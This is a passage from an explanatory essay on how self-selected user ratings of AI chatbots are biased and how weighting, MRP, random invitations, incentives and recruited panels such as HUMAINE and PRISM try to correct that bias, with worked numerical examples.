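Here Nⱼ is the number of people in cell j, N is the size of the whole population and ȳⱼ is the average rating from the cell's raters. The analyst needs to know each rater's cell and the size of every cell in the population. The method assumes that the raters in a cell are like a random sample of everyone in it.

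In the earlier income example, low-income people were 30% of a chatbot's users but 10% of its raters. If raters are typical of their income group, post-stratification gives 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 80% = 74%, the true share of satisfied users. But if 75% of low-income raters are satisfied, compared with 60% of all low-income users, the unweighted average is 79.5% and the weighted average is 78.5%. Weighting then removes one point of the 5.5-point error.

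Weighting can even increase the error. If 90% of low-income raters were satisfied, the unweighted average would be 81% and the weighted one 83%, because weighting triples the influence of the group with the most misleading ratings.

This happens in real surveys too. Pew Research Center cites two studies of opt-in online surveys in which demographic weighting often barely reduced the bias and sometimes increased it. Mercer (2017) presented a comparison of 17 online samples in which weighting increased the error in 12. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) concluded that choosing the right variables makes a big difference to accuracy, while complex statistical methods matter much less.

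Sometimes an analyst knows only separate totals, such as how many users are women and how many are over 65, but not how many are both. A method called raking adjusts the weights so that the ratings match one total, then the next, and repeats this until they match every total. Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella (2025) point out in *Making Online Polls More Accurate* that the combinations can still be wrong. The weighted ratings might include the right number of women and the right number of people over 65, but too few women over 65.

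### Inverse-probability weighting

Inverse-probability weighting starts from each person's chance of rating. If rater i had a chance πᵢ of rating and gave the rating yᵢ, then

corrected average = Σ (yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ (1/πᵢ).

Someone with a 1% chance of rating therefore counts as 100 people, and someone with a 4% chance as 25.

Analysts have to estimate each person's chance of leaving a rating, usually with a logistic regression that compares raters with non-raters. Pollsters need a census or a separate representative sample to get data on non-raters. The company behind a chatbot already has such data, because its logs cover everyone who uses the product. Its regression can include how often people use the chatbot, how long they have had an account and whether they pay.

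Suppose the chatbot in the income example has 50,000 users, of whom 1,000 rate it. The 100 low-income raters represent 15,000 users, so each gets a weight of 150. The other 900 represent 35,000 users, so each gets a weight of about 39. If raters are typical of their income group, the result is again 74%. With only two groups, the method is equivalent to post-stratification, but it can also handle characteristics that are hard to divide into cells.

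Weighting makes the estimate less precise. By Kish's formula, these 1,000 weighted ratings have an effective sample size of about 692. The loss of precision is much greater when a few people have very large weights, so analysts often cap the weights, which brings back some of the bias.

The method requires that everyone in the target population has some chance of rating, and that the regression includes every characteristic that affects both whether people rate and how satisfied they are. It therefore cannot recover the views of people in the coverage gap, who have no chance of rating.

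### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Smaller cells make post-stratification's assumption more plausible. Young Norwegian subscribers probably have more in common with each other than young users in general do. But an analyst who divides users by age, country, education and subscription soon has thousands of cells, many with one or two raters or none.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, deals with this by letting small cells borrow information from others. *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data with potential applications to health disparities* (2023) traces the method to a 1997 paper by Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little. A regression first estimates the average opinion in each cell, and post-stratification then combines the estimates according to the cells' true sizes. Arletti and colleagues give a simplified formula:

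corrected average = Σ (Nⱼ/N) × (ȳⱼ + δⱼȳ)/(1 + δⱼ), where δⱼ = σⱼ²/(nⱼτ²).

Here nⱼ is the number of raters in the cell, σⱼ² is the variance of opinion within it, τ² is the variance between cells and ȳ is the overall average. When a cell has fewer raters, δⱼ is larger and the estimate is closer to the overall average.

Suppose that 78% of users are satisfied overall, the variance within a cell is 0.17 and cells typically differ by 10 percentage points, so τ² is 0.01. If nine of a cell's ten raters are satisfied, the estimate for the cell is 82% rather than the raw 90%. If 900 of 1,000 are satisfied, the estimate is 90%. A full model also uses similarities between cells, so an estimate for retired Norwegian graduates would draw on ratings from other retired people, other Norwegians and other graduates.

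MRP needs a count of the people with each combination of characteristics, which a census may not provide. It also needs a reasonably accurate regression, and it still assumes that raters and non-raters with the same characteristics have similar opinions.

Analysts can combine a model of who rates with a model of what people think. In large samples, this "doubly robust" estimate is accurate if either model is correct. It offers little protection when both models omit the same important characteristic, such as income, because nobody recorded it.

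### The Xbox election survey

The best-known success of MRP with self-selected data is a survey on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) analysed 750,148 responses from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of respondents but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of respondents but 19% of voters. The unadjusted answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama.

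Respondents had to give their sex, race, age, education, state, party, political ideology and 2008 vote when they first took part. These eight characteristics combine to form 176,256 cells, with an average of about two respondents each. One regression estimated how likely people in each cell were to support one of the two main candidates, and a second estimated how likely those supporters were to choose Obama. Wang and colleagues took the cell sizes from 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters, because the government's population survey has no question about party.

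The day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. The median error across the 50 states and Washington, DC, was 1.8 points. Even for women aged 65 and over, who must have been rare among Xbox users, the estimate of Obama's support was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

The large sample can't explain this by itself, since the *Literary Digest* had nearly seven times as many respondents. The researchers also had unusually useful information about each respondent and knew roughly how common each combination of characteristics was among voters. Party and past vote predict a person's current vote very well, so people within a cell mostly agree and self-selection has less effect on the result. Suppose 95% of people in a cell support Obama and his supporters are twice as likely to answer as the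 others. The observed share is then 97%, only two points too high. If the cell were evenly split, the observed share would be 67%, which is 17 points too high.

Adjusting for party also removed much of the false movement in the polls described earlier, as Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) found.

Elections may be an unusually favourable case. *The Accuracy of Measurements* quotes a 2013 task force of American pollsters, which found that non-random samples had often done well in elections but that the evidence was less clear elsewhere. Cerina and Duch note in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* that recent successes of MRP with unrepresentative samples depended on high-quality data, large samples or both.

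For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to a past vote might be whether a user renewed a subscription or kept having to rephrase requests. The company has these records for both raters and non-raters, and they may predict satisfaction better than age or income does. They would still help only with estimating satisfaction, because weighting cannot make star ratings measure opinions of AI. The Xbox survey didn't have this problem because it included direct questions about the vote it was meant to predict.

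### Cisco's topic-based correction

Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco adapted these methods to thumbs feedback in the 2026 paper that gave the earlier workplace example. They group conversations by topic instead of people by demographic characteristics. Software converts each prompt into numbers that represent its meaning and groups similar prompts. A two-stage model then estimates how often conversations on each topic receive feedback and how often that feedback is positive, drawing on data from other topics when a topic has few conversations. The method then weights each topic by its share of all conversations.

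To test the method against a known answer, the researchers took 20,000 AI replies from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every reply from 1 to 10. They counted a score of 7 or more as a satisfied user, so the true satisfaction rate was 62.5%. They then hid the scores and simulated users who gave feedback on only some replies. The researchers left out about half of the replies because the software couldn't assign them to a topic. A company that did the same with real conversations would have no estimate for the unusual ones.

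In the simulation, satisfied users rated between 2% and 12% of replies, depending on the topic. Dissatisfied users were more likely to rate, by a factor that also varied between topics. The table shows how many percentage points three estimates were from the truth as the researchers raised the upper limit on that factor.

| Upper limit on the factor | Plain average | Topic weights only | With prior knowledge of response rates |
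|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the plain average's error as 25 to 43 points, but the 25 appears to be a misprint for 2.5. The most sophisticated model's error ranged from 4 to 13 points. It was the least accurate of the three methods when dissatisfied users were no more likely than others to leave a rating, because it corrected for a bias that wasn't there.

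Topic weights alone helped only a little, since dissatisfied users were still more likely to rate within each topic. Other models allowed for this difference but made only weak assumptions about its size. At the main setting, with an upper limit of 10, these models and the topic-weights model missed the true share of satisfied users by 22 to 33 points. One of the models with weak assumptions overestimated it at 85%.

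### Why the ratings cannot settle the answer

The weaker models failed because very different levels of satisfaction can produce the same ratings. Suppose that 10,000 conversations about one topic receive 100 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down clicks. At least three explanations fit these counts exactly:

| Satisfied users | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 1.25% |
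| 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 80% | 1.25% | 5% |

Two counts are too few to estimate three unknown quantities. More ratings in the same proportions would not help, and neither would checking how well a model fits the ratings. In the Cisco test, the topic-weights model predicted the feedback almost as well as the best model, but its estimate of satisfaction was 26 points too low.

The missing information has to come from outside the ratings. Morandi and Viswanathan's best model used informative priors, which are starting assumptions with a range of uncertainty around them. It assumed that satisfied users rate around 7% of replies and that dissatisfied users are around two and a half times as likely to rate. It made no strong assumption about how many users were satisfied.

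The estimate depended heavily on the assumption that satisfied users rate 7% of the time. In the main simulation, about 4.4% of replies got a thumbs-up, which at that rate implies that roughly 62% of users were satisfied, almost exactly the true figure. An assumed rate of 5% would have given 87%, and 10% would have given 44%. The simulated users did have an average rate of 7%, but a company could hardly count on its assumption being so accurate. Cider Chat's users, for example, rated only 0.6% of turns.

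In 50 repetitions with different simulated users, the best model's 95% interval always contained the true figure, but it was typically about 40 percentage points wide. A random sample of about two dozen users would give an equally precise estimate. The topic-weights model's intervals were only about six points wide and never contained the true figure.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that companies that don't know their response rates estimate them from feedback counts. A company would double the share of interactions that get a thumbs-up to estimate how often satisfied users rate. It would divide thumbs-down clicks by thumbs-up clicks to estimate how much more likely dissatisfied users are to rate. Both estimates are right only if half of the users are satisfied, so they pull the estimated share of satisfied users towards 50%. The researchers reply that their ranges are wide enough to cover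 any plausible product, which they take to be one that satisfies between 30% and 70% of its users.

The researchers also treated GPT-4's scores as the truth and assumed every simulated user rated accordingly. The test shows how well the method can undo a bias they designed, not how satisfied real people are or whether they notice mistakes.

### The deployment with 34% positive feedback

In the workplace deployment mentioned earlier, 34% of the feedback was positive. The 83% given as the deployment's true quality is only an estimate. Morandi and Viswanathan take both figures from *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), a technical disclosure that Morandi co-wrote.

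If 83% of users were satisfied, dissatisfied users must have been about nine and a half times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. Of 10,000 users, for example, 8,300 would be satisfied and 1,700 dissatisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users and 9.5% of the dissatisfied users rated, there would be 83 thumbs-up and about 162 thumbs-down, or 34% positive.

A ratio of 9.5 is possible, but Morandi and Viswanathan themselves describe 1.5 to 6 as typical. With 34% positive feedback, a ratio of 1.5 would mean that 44% of users were satisfied, and a ratio of 6 would mean 76%. Their shortcut of dividing thumbs-down by thumbs-up clicks would give a ratio of only 1.9. The 83% is also above the range of 30% to 70% that they consider wide enough to cover any commercial product.

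Some of the gap could come from differences between topics. The researchers report that some types of interaction in the deployment were more than 28 times as likely to receive feedback as others. If people mostly rated the kinds of request that the system handled badly, dissatisfied users would be heavily over-represented, even if everyone asking about a given topic was equally likely to leave a rating. Weighting the ratings by topic could correct that over-representation.

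But the earlier disclosure's core method used only topic weights, and that version performed badly in the later simulation. If that method produced the 83%, the true figure could be higher or lower, depending on who rated within each topic. The example is good reason to suspect that the raw 34% was too low, but it is weak evidence for 83%.

### Missing demographic data

Wang and colleagues could weight by race and education because they had asked everyone about both. AI companies often don't have this information. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), OpenAI does not collect users' gender and infers it from first names. It counts only names that belong to one gender more than 95% of the time, according to its guide to the data. Users report their own ages, and the age figures omit those who haven't. The published tables cover country, subscription plan and topic, among other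 things, but not income or race.

Companies may also be unable to collect the data they need. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, forbids processing data that reveal someone's racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Weighting by income requires the income distribution of all users, so asking only the raters about their income would not be enough. Census figures can't supply that distribution, since a chatbot's users differ from the general population.

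Researchers can link usage to outside records, but privacy safeguards limit what they can calculate. According to a Harvard summary of Chatterji and colleagues' 2025 study of ChatGPT, an outside company held the employment data, and the researchers could run only pre-approved queries that returned group totals. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* adds that the queries returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. That rule would allow broad comparisons by occupation but not the very small cells used in the Xbox study. Even a group of 100 users would contain only about two raters if 2% of users rate.

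A company could instead guess people's income from their neighbourhood, their phone or what they tell the chatbot. To find the size of each income group, it would have to do this for all its users, including the great majority who never rated anything. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a debt probably doesn't expect the company to record a guess about their income. The company would also have to protect those records from leaks and resist using them for advertising or pricing.

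Despite this drawback, guesses that are often wrong would improve accuracy only slightly. Suppose the company in the income example guesses correctly for 80% of people in each income group. It would label 38% of users and 26% of raters as low-income, and most of the raters with that label would actually have higher incomes. Weighting by these labels would lower the estimate only from 78% to 77.3%, although the true figure is 74%.

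Weighting by topic doesn't require guessing anyone's income, but it also doesn't correct a demographic skew. If low-income people were 30% of users and 10% of raters in every topic, the weighted estimate would still be 78%.

In practice, topic and income overlap somewhat. Chatterji and colleagues found that educated people in highly paid professional jobs were more likely to use ChatGPT for work. But even a strong overlap might not help much. Suppose half of the chatbot's users ask about work and half about personal matters, and low-income people make up 10% of those asking about work and 50% of those asking about personal matters. If better-off users are still nearly four times as likely to rate as low-income ones, weighting by topic lowers the estimate only from 78% to 77.7%.

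## Collecting ratings from chosen samples

Weighting cannot recover the opinions of users who didn't submit ratings and would have answered differently from those who did. To learn those opinions, a company has to choose people first and then ask them for ratings.

### Asking a random set of users

The smallest change would be to ask randomly chosen users a question, then follow up with some of those who don't answer.

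Suppose a company asks 2,000 random users whether they are satisfied. Only 400 reply, and 86% of them say yes. The company then picks 200 of the 1,600 who ignored the question and offers them a small payment. All 200 answer, and 66% say yes. Those who replied at once make up 20% of the sample and the others 80%, so

estimated share = 0.2 × 86% + 0.8 × 66% = 70%.

The estimate from only 600 answers has a margin of error of about five points either way. In the earlier example, two million voluntary ratings gave an estimate of 86%.

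Getting an answer from everyone is unrealistic, however. If only half of the 200 had replied, the company would know nothing about 40% of its users. If the percentages among those who did answer were the same, the true share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 44%, if nobody in the missing 40% was satisfied, to 84%, if they all were. It is therefore often better to spend money on a second or third attempt to reach the same people than on extra invitations.

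This design measures satisfaction among users. It could not have included Ruth, the school secretary, in January, but it could have once she started using the chatbot in March.

### Invitations to hotel guests

Some of the best evidence on how inviting people to post reviews affects ratings comes from hotels. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, studied a hotel group that emailed guests a private satisfaction survey after their stay. Between January 2014 and May 2015, the group randomly chose about a quarter of the 389,789 guests in her data who completed the survey and invited them to post a public review as well. The rest could still post one without an invitation. Karaman had every guest's private score out of ten, so she could compare the guests who posted reviews with those who didn't.

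Her estimates imply these chances of posting a review:

| Private score | Without an invitation | With an invitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

Without an invitation, a furious guest was more than six times as likely to post as one who gave a seven. With an invitation, the ratio fell to 1.6. Karaman summarised the change with a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

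divergence = Σ αₛ × log(αₛ/βₛ).

Here αₛ is the share of all survey takers who gave score s, and βₛ is the share among those who posted reviews. The divergence is zero when the two groups have the same distribution of scores. It was 0.078 for uninvited reviewers and 0.016 for invited ones, so invitations made the distribution of ratings much more representative.

Invitations did not correct the average. At a typical hotel in the data, guests' private scores averaged the equivalent of 4.41 stars. Karaman estimates that reviewers' private scores would average 4.50 if the hotel invited nobody and 4.52 if it invited everyone. The table suggests that two effects of inviting guests offset each other. Invitations drew in more guests with middling opinions, which lowered the average. But furious guests were more than twice as likely as delighted ones to post uninvited, and invitations removed this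 imbalance, which raised the average.

Only about 2% of the guests who received Karaman's benchmark survey completed it, and she had to limit her data to members of the hotel group's loyalty programme. Her benchmark of 4.41 may therefore not be close to the average for all guests.

Asking people for ratings in one place can also change the ratings they leave elsewhere. When 151 American hotels tried the invitations for a week, their one-star reviews on TripAdvisor fell by an estimated 48% over the following months, relative to other hotels in the group. The estimate is imprecise, but it is consistent with Karaman's suggestion that angry guests often complain only once. An AI company that collected complaints privately might therefore see its app-store score rise even if its users were no more satisfied.

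Invitations had worse results on TripAdvisor itself. *The Hidden Cost of Asking for Reviews*, in HKUST Business Review, describes a study of more than 700,000 reviews of over 500 hotels. The study compared each hotel's TripAdvisor ratings before and after the hotel began emailing invitations through the site, using Expedia, which had no such tool, as a control. The article reports that a hotel's total monthly reviews rose by 34.3% and its average rating by 0.151 stars, while unprompted reviews fell and the text became vaguer.

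How the hotels chose whom to invite may explain some of the difference. The hotel group Karaman studied picked guests at random, but she cites press reports that some hotels using TripAdvisor's tool invited only guests they expected to be pleased. Similarly, an AI company that invites random users to leave a rating samples users differently from one that prompts them after a successful task, even if the wording is identical.

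*What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?* (Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin, 2019) examines whether people with moderate experiences drop out of the pool of potential reviewers sooner than people with extreme ones. If so, asking for ratings early should produce a more representative set than asking late.

### Payments and other incentives

Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers, requires first-time visitors who have viewed three items, such as salaries or reviews, to submit a review before they can see more. In *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, Marinescu, Klein and colleagues compared reviews submitted for access with voluntary ones, using a sample of 188,623 reviews from 2013 to 2016. After adjusting for differences between the reviewers, they found that voluntary reviews were 1.4 percentage points more likely to give one star and 4.3 points more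 likely to give five.

The extra one-star and five-star ratings in the voluntary reviews nearly cancelled out, so the average was only 0.035 stars higher than in the incentivised reviews. But the ranking of industries still changed, with consulting above advertising and marketing in the incentivised reviews and below it in the voluntary ones. The incentivised ranking isn't necessarily right, since people who visit Glassdoor may be unhappier at work than people who don't.

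To get a benchmark, Marinescu and colleagues ran an experiment with 639 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. They required some participants to rate their main employer, and all of them did. Others could decline without losing their 20-cent fee. Of those offered nothing extra, 67% gave a rating. Offering an additional 15 cents raised this to 84%, but an additional five cents made no difference. A reminder that reviews help other people raised it to 82%, although this increase was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

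The researchers report an average of 4.02 stars from people who had to rate and 2.30 from people who could decline and were offered nothing. The second average is hard to believe because, given how widely the reported scores varied, almost everyone would have had to give either one star or five. The researchers seem to have counted each refusal as zero stars. If so, the people who did rate averaged about 3.4, and the gap shrinks from 1.7 stars to 0.6.

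Marinescu and colleagues no longer detected a bias when they used the larger payment or the appeal to help others, but each group had only about 50 people, so they could easily have missed a modest one. The appeal also lowered the ratings of participants who were required to rate, which suggests that an invitation can affect the ratings people give as well as who chooses to give them.

More representative ratings don't necessarily help customers choose. *Airbnb study sheds light on whether incentivizing customer reviews makes a difference* (2023) describes a field experiment by Andrey Fradkin and colleagues in which paying for reviews did not improve later transactions and, by some measures, led to worse matches. This gives a shopping site a reason to hesitate to pay for reviews, but it matters less to a company that only wants to know what its users think.

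In *Biases in online reputation systems*, Sterner (2026) surveys research on such remedies and concludes that they often reduce one distortion but worsen another. For example, collecting more reviews reduces random noise but may increase selection bias.

### Open voting sites

Sites that compare AI models could choose their voters, but the best-known ones let anyone take part. Arena, also called LMArena, still releases only one clue to who voted, the language of the prompt, but this is enough to show large disagreements between language groups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* reports that, for the five pairs of models that most divided these groups, there was a 42–47% chance that two different groups favoured different models. Differences in taste may not explain all of this, because the groups may also have asked about different things.

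The French government's site has even less information about its voters. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that it had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. They call participation "voluntary and self-selected" and say that users skew towards people already interested in AI or digital tools. The site doesn't ask for anyone's age, education or occupation, so its operators can't weight the votes. *What Wins a Vote?* points out that the released data doesn't identify repeat voters either, so outsiders can't tell whether a few enthusiasts cast a large share of the votes.

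These gaps result from a deliberate choice to let visitors start without an account, which protects their privacy and makes it easier for people with little technical knowledge to take part. But the site may publish any prompt, so people often don't ask it work-related or confidential questions.

The mix of voters could soon change a great deal. The site has had about 300,000 visitors, and Termignon and colleagues expect more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through Pix, a national digital skills course. If students and older adults prefer different models, the ranking could change without any model getting better or worse, and researchers could not tell why from the data.

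### HUMAINE

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project that recruited 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. The researchers aimed for similar numbers of participants in each of 22 groups. Each country's groups were three age bands, four ethnic groups and either three or five political affiliations.

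Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three rounds. The participant then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four qualities, such as reasoning and communication style. The median conversation had six turns.

Participants agreed to take part before they saw any replies, so a person annoyed by a bad answer was no more likely to be included in the data than a person who barely noticed it, unless people abandoned the task partway. Thumbs feedback lacks this protection because users decide whether to click after reading the reply.

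Petrova and colleagues estimated a base score θ for each model and an adjustment for each group. They then weighted the adjustments by each group's share of the population:

population score = θ + (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment)/√3.

Each adjustment in the formula is a weighted average across groups of one kind, such as age groups. The model adds these adjustments together, so it can't capture a preference specific to a combination of groups, say older black Conservatives. The researchers describe the weights as census data, but neither country's census records political affiliation, so the weights for that must come from elsewhere.

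Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older group.

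Some of this movement must be chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But chance would have affected the rankings by ethnic and political group too, so it doesn't easily explain why the shifts were so much larger between age groups.

Differences of this kind can reverse a result on an open site. Suppose 60% of adults under 35 prefer model A to model B, compared with 44% of older adults. If 70% of a site's voters are under 35, A wins with 55% of the vote. But if under-35s make up 28% of adults, B would win a representative vote with just over 51%.

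Some questions were hard to answer even with a balanced sample. Participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% when choosing an overall winner. Someone who asks two chatbots for a soup recipe, for example, learns little about how either would respond to a dangerous request. As on Arena, the votes also don't measure satisfaction with either model.

HUMAINE groups participants by age, ethnicity and politics, but not by income, education or gender, so its weights would not correct the sample if poorer people were scarce within every group. All the participants came from Prolific, a panel of people who have signed up to take paid studies, so the sample misses people who are offline or would never join such a panel.

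The three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to that panel and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion that AI companies need demographically balanced samples. This doesn't make the finding about age wrong. The researchers have released their data, which *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* has used to compare ethnic groups.

Recruiting people also costs money, whereas the French site doesn't pay its voters. Participants earned £9 an hour and typically took 15 minutes per comparison, so they earned about £2.25 for each one. The study collected 119,890 judgements, five per comparison, so it covered about 24,000 comparisons and paid participants roughly £54,000 before any fees.

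### PRISM and later datasets

PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, is a precedent for this approach. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, asked about their backgrounds and views, and had them talk to 21 language models. Participants scored replies from 1 to 100, so someone who disliked every reply could give them all low scores. Researchers could also link each score to that participant's views on AI. But the sample averaged only 20 people per country, far too few to represent most of the countries.

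Meta's Community Alignment dataset (2025) covers fewer countries in more depth, with nearly 200,000 comparisons by about 3,000 people in the United States, Brazil, France, India and Italy. Because each person made more than 60 comparisons on average, the number of people is a better guide than the number of comparisons to how precisely the data measure a country's preferences.

### Careless and automated respondents

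People in opt-in panels are paid to finish, and some click through without reading. Their answers distort estimates of rare experiences more than estimates of closely divided preferences. Suppose 3% of participants answer at random. If 60% of the others prefer model A, the result falls only to 59.7%. If 1% of the others say that a chatbot has seriously harmed them, the result rises to about 2.5%, because half of the random clickers also say yes and make up most of those reporting harm.

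Pew Research Center showed in 2022 that opt-in panels can produce false answers. It asked members of one panel whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of adults under 30 said yes. Estimates of rare experiences, and results for young people, therefore need particular caution.

HUMAINE used an AI model to detect one-word messages, repeated text and other signs of low effort. It removed participants who received three warnings, who made up less than 1.6% of the sample. The true share of careless participants could be higher, because this figure includes only those the model caught.

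Automated respondents are harder to catch. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an AI agent he had built to take surveys passed 99.8% of the checks for inattention. A participant who let a chatbot write their messages in a study like HUMAINE might look unusually diligent, and the study would then record the chatbot's preferences among AI systems instead of the participant's.

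### Surveys that include people who don't use AI

Even a perfect sample of users would leave out non-users, so to learn what the public thinks, researchers have to sample from all adults and ask about AI directly. However, a random sample of ordinary size contains few people from small groups. If 5% of adults are digitally excluded (have little or no internet access), a survey of 3,000 adults would include about 150 of them, and estimates for that group would have a margin of error of plus or minus eight percentage points.

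Researchers can recruit extra people from such a group and give each of them less weight in the national figure. With 600 digitally excluded people among the 3,000, the margin of error for that group falls to four points. Each of them counts as a quarter of a person, and everyone else as about 1.19. The national figure loses little precision, because its effective sample size by Kish's formula drops only from 3,000 to about 2,630.

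The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research organisations, used this approach in a survey of about 3,500 people in the UK, published in 2025. They recruited extra people from three groups: those with low incomes, those who were digitally excluded, and those from black and Asian backgrounds. The questions covered uses such as facial recognition by the police and software that assesses benefit claims. Like Daniel, the rejected job applicant, people subject to these systems normally have no app to rate.

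Reaching digitally excluded people usually means telephoning or visiting them, which costs more than an online questionnaire. Many still refuse, and people who distrust institutions may be especially likely to do so. Someone who has never used a chatbot also can't say which of two models gives better answers, so such a survey can't replace a comparison like HUMAINE. These surveys are also slow, and a chatbot may change several times between the interviews and the published results. Opinions about the police using facial recognition are less likely to depend on the latest version of the technology.
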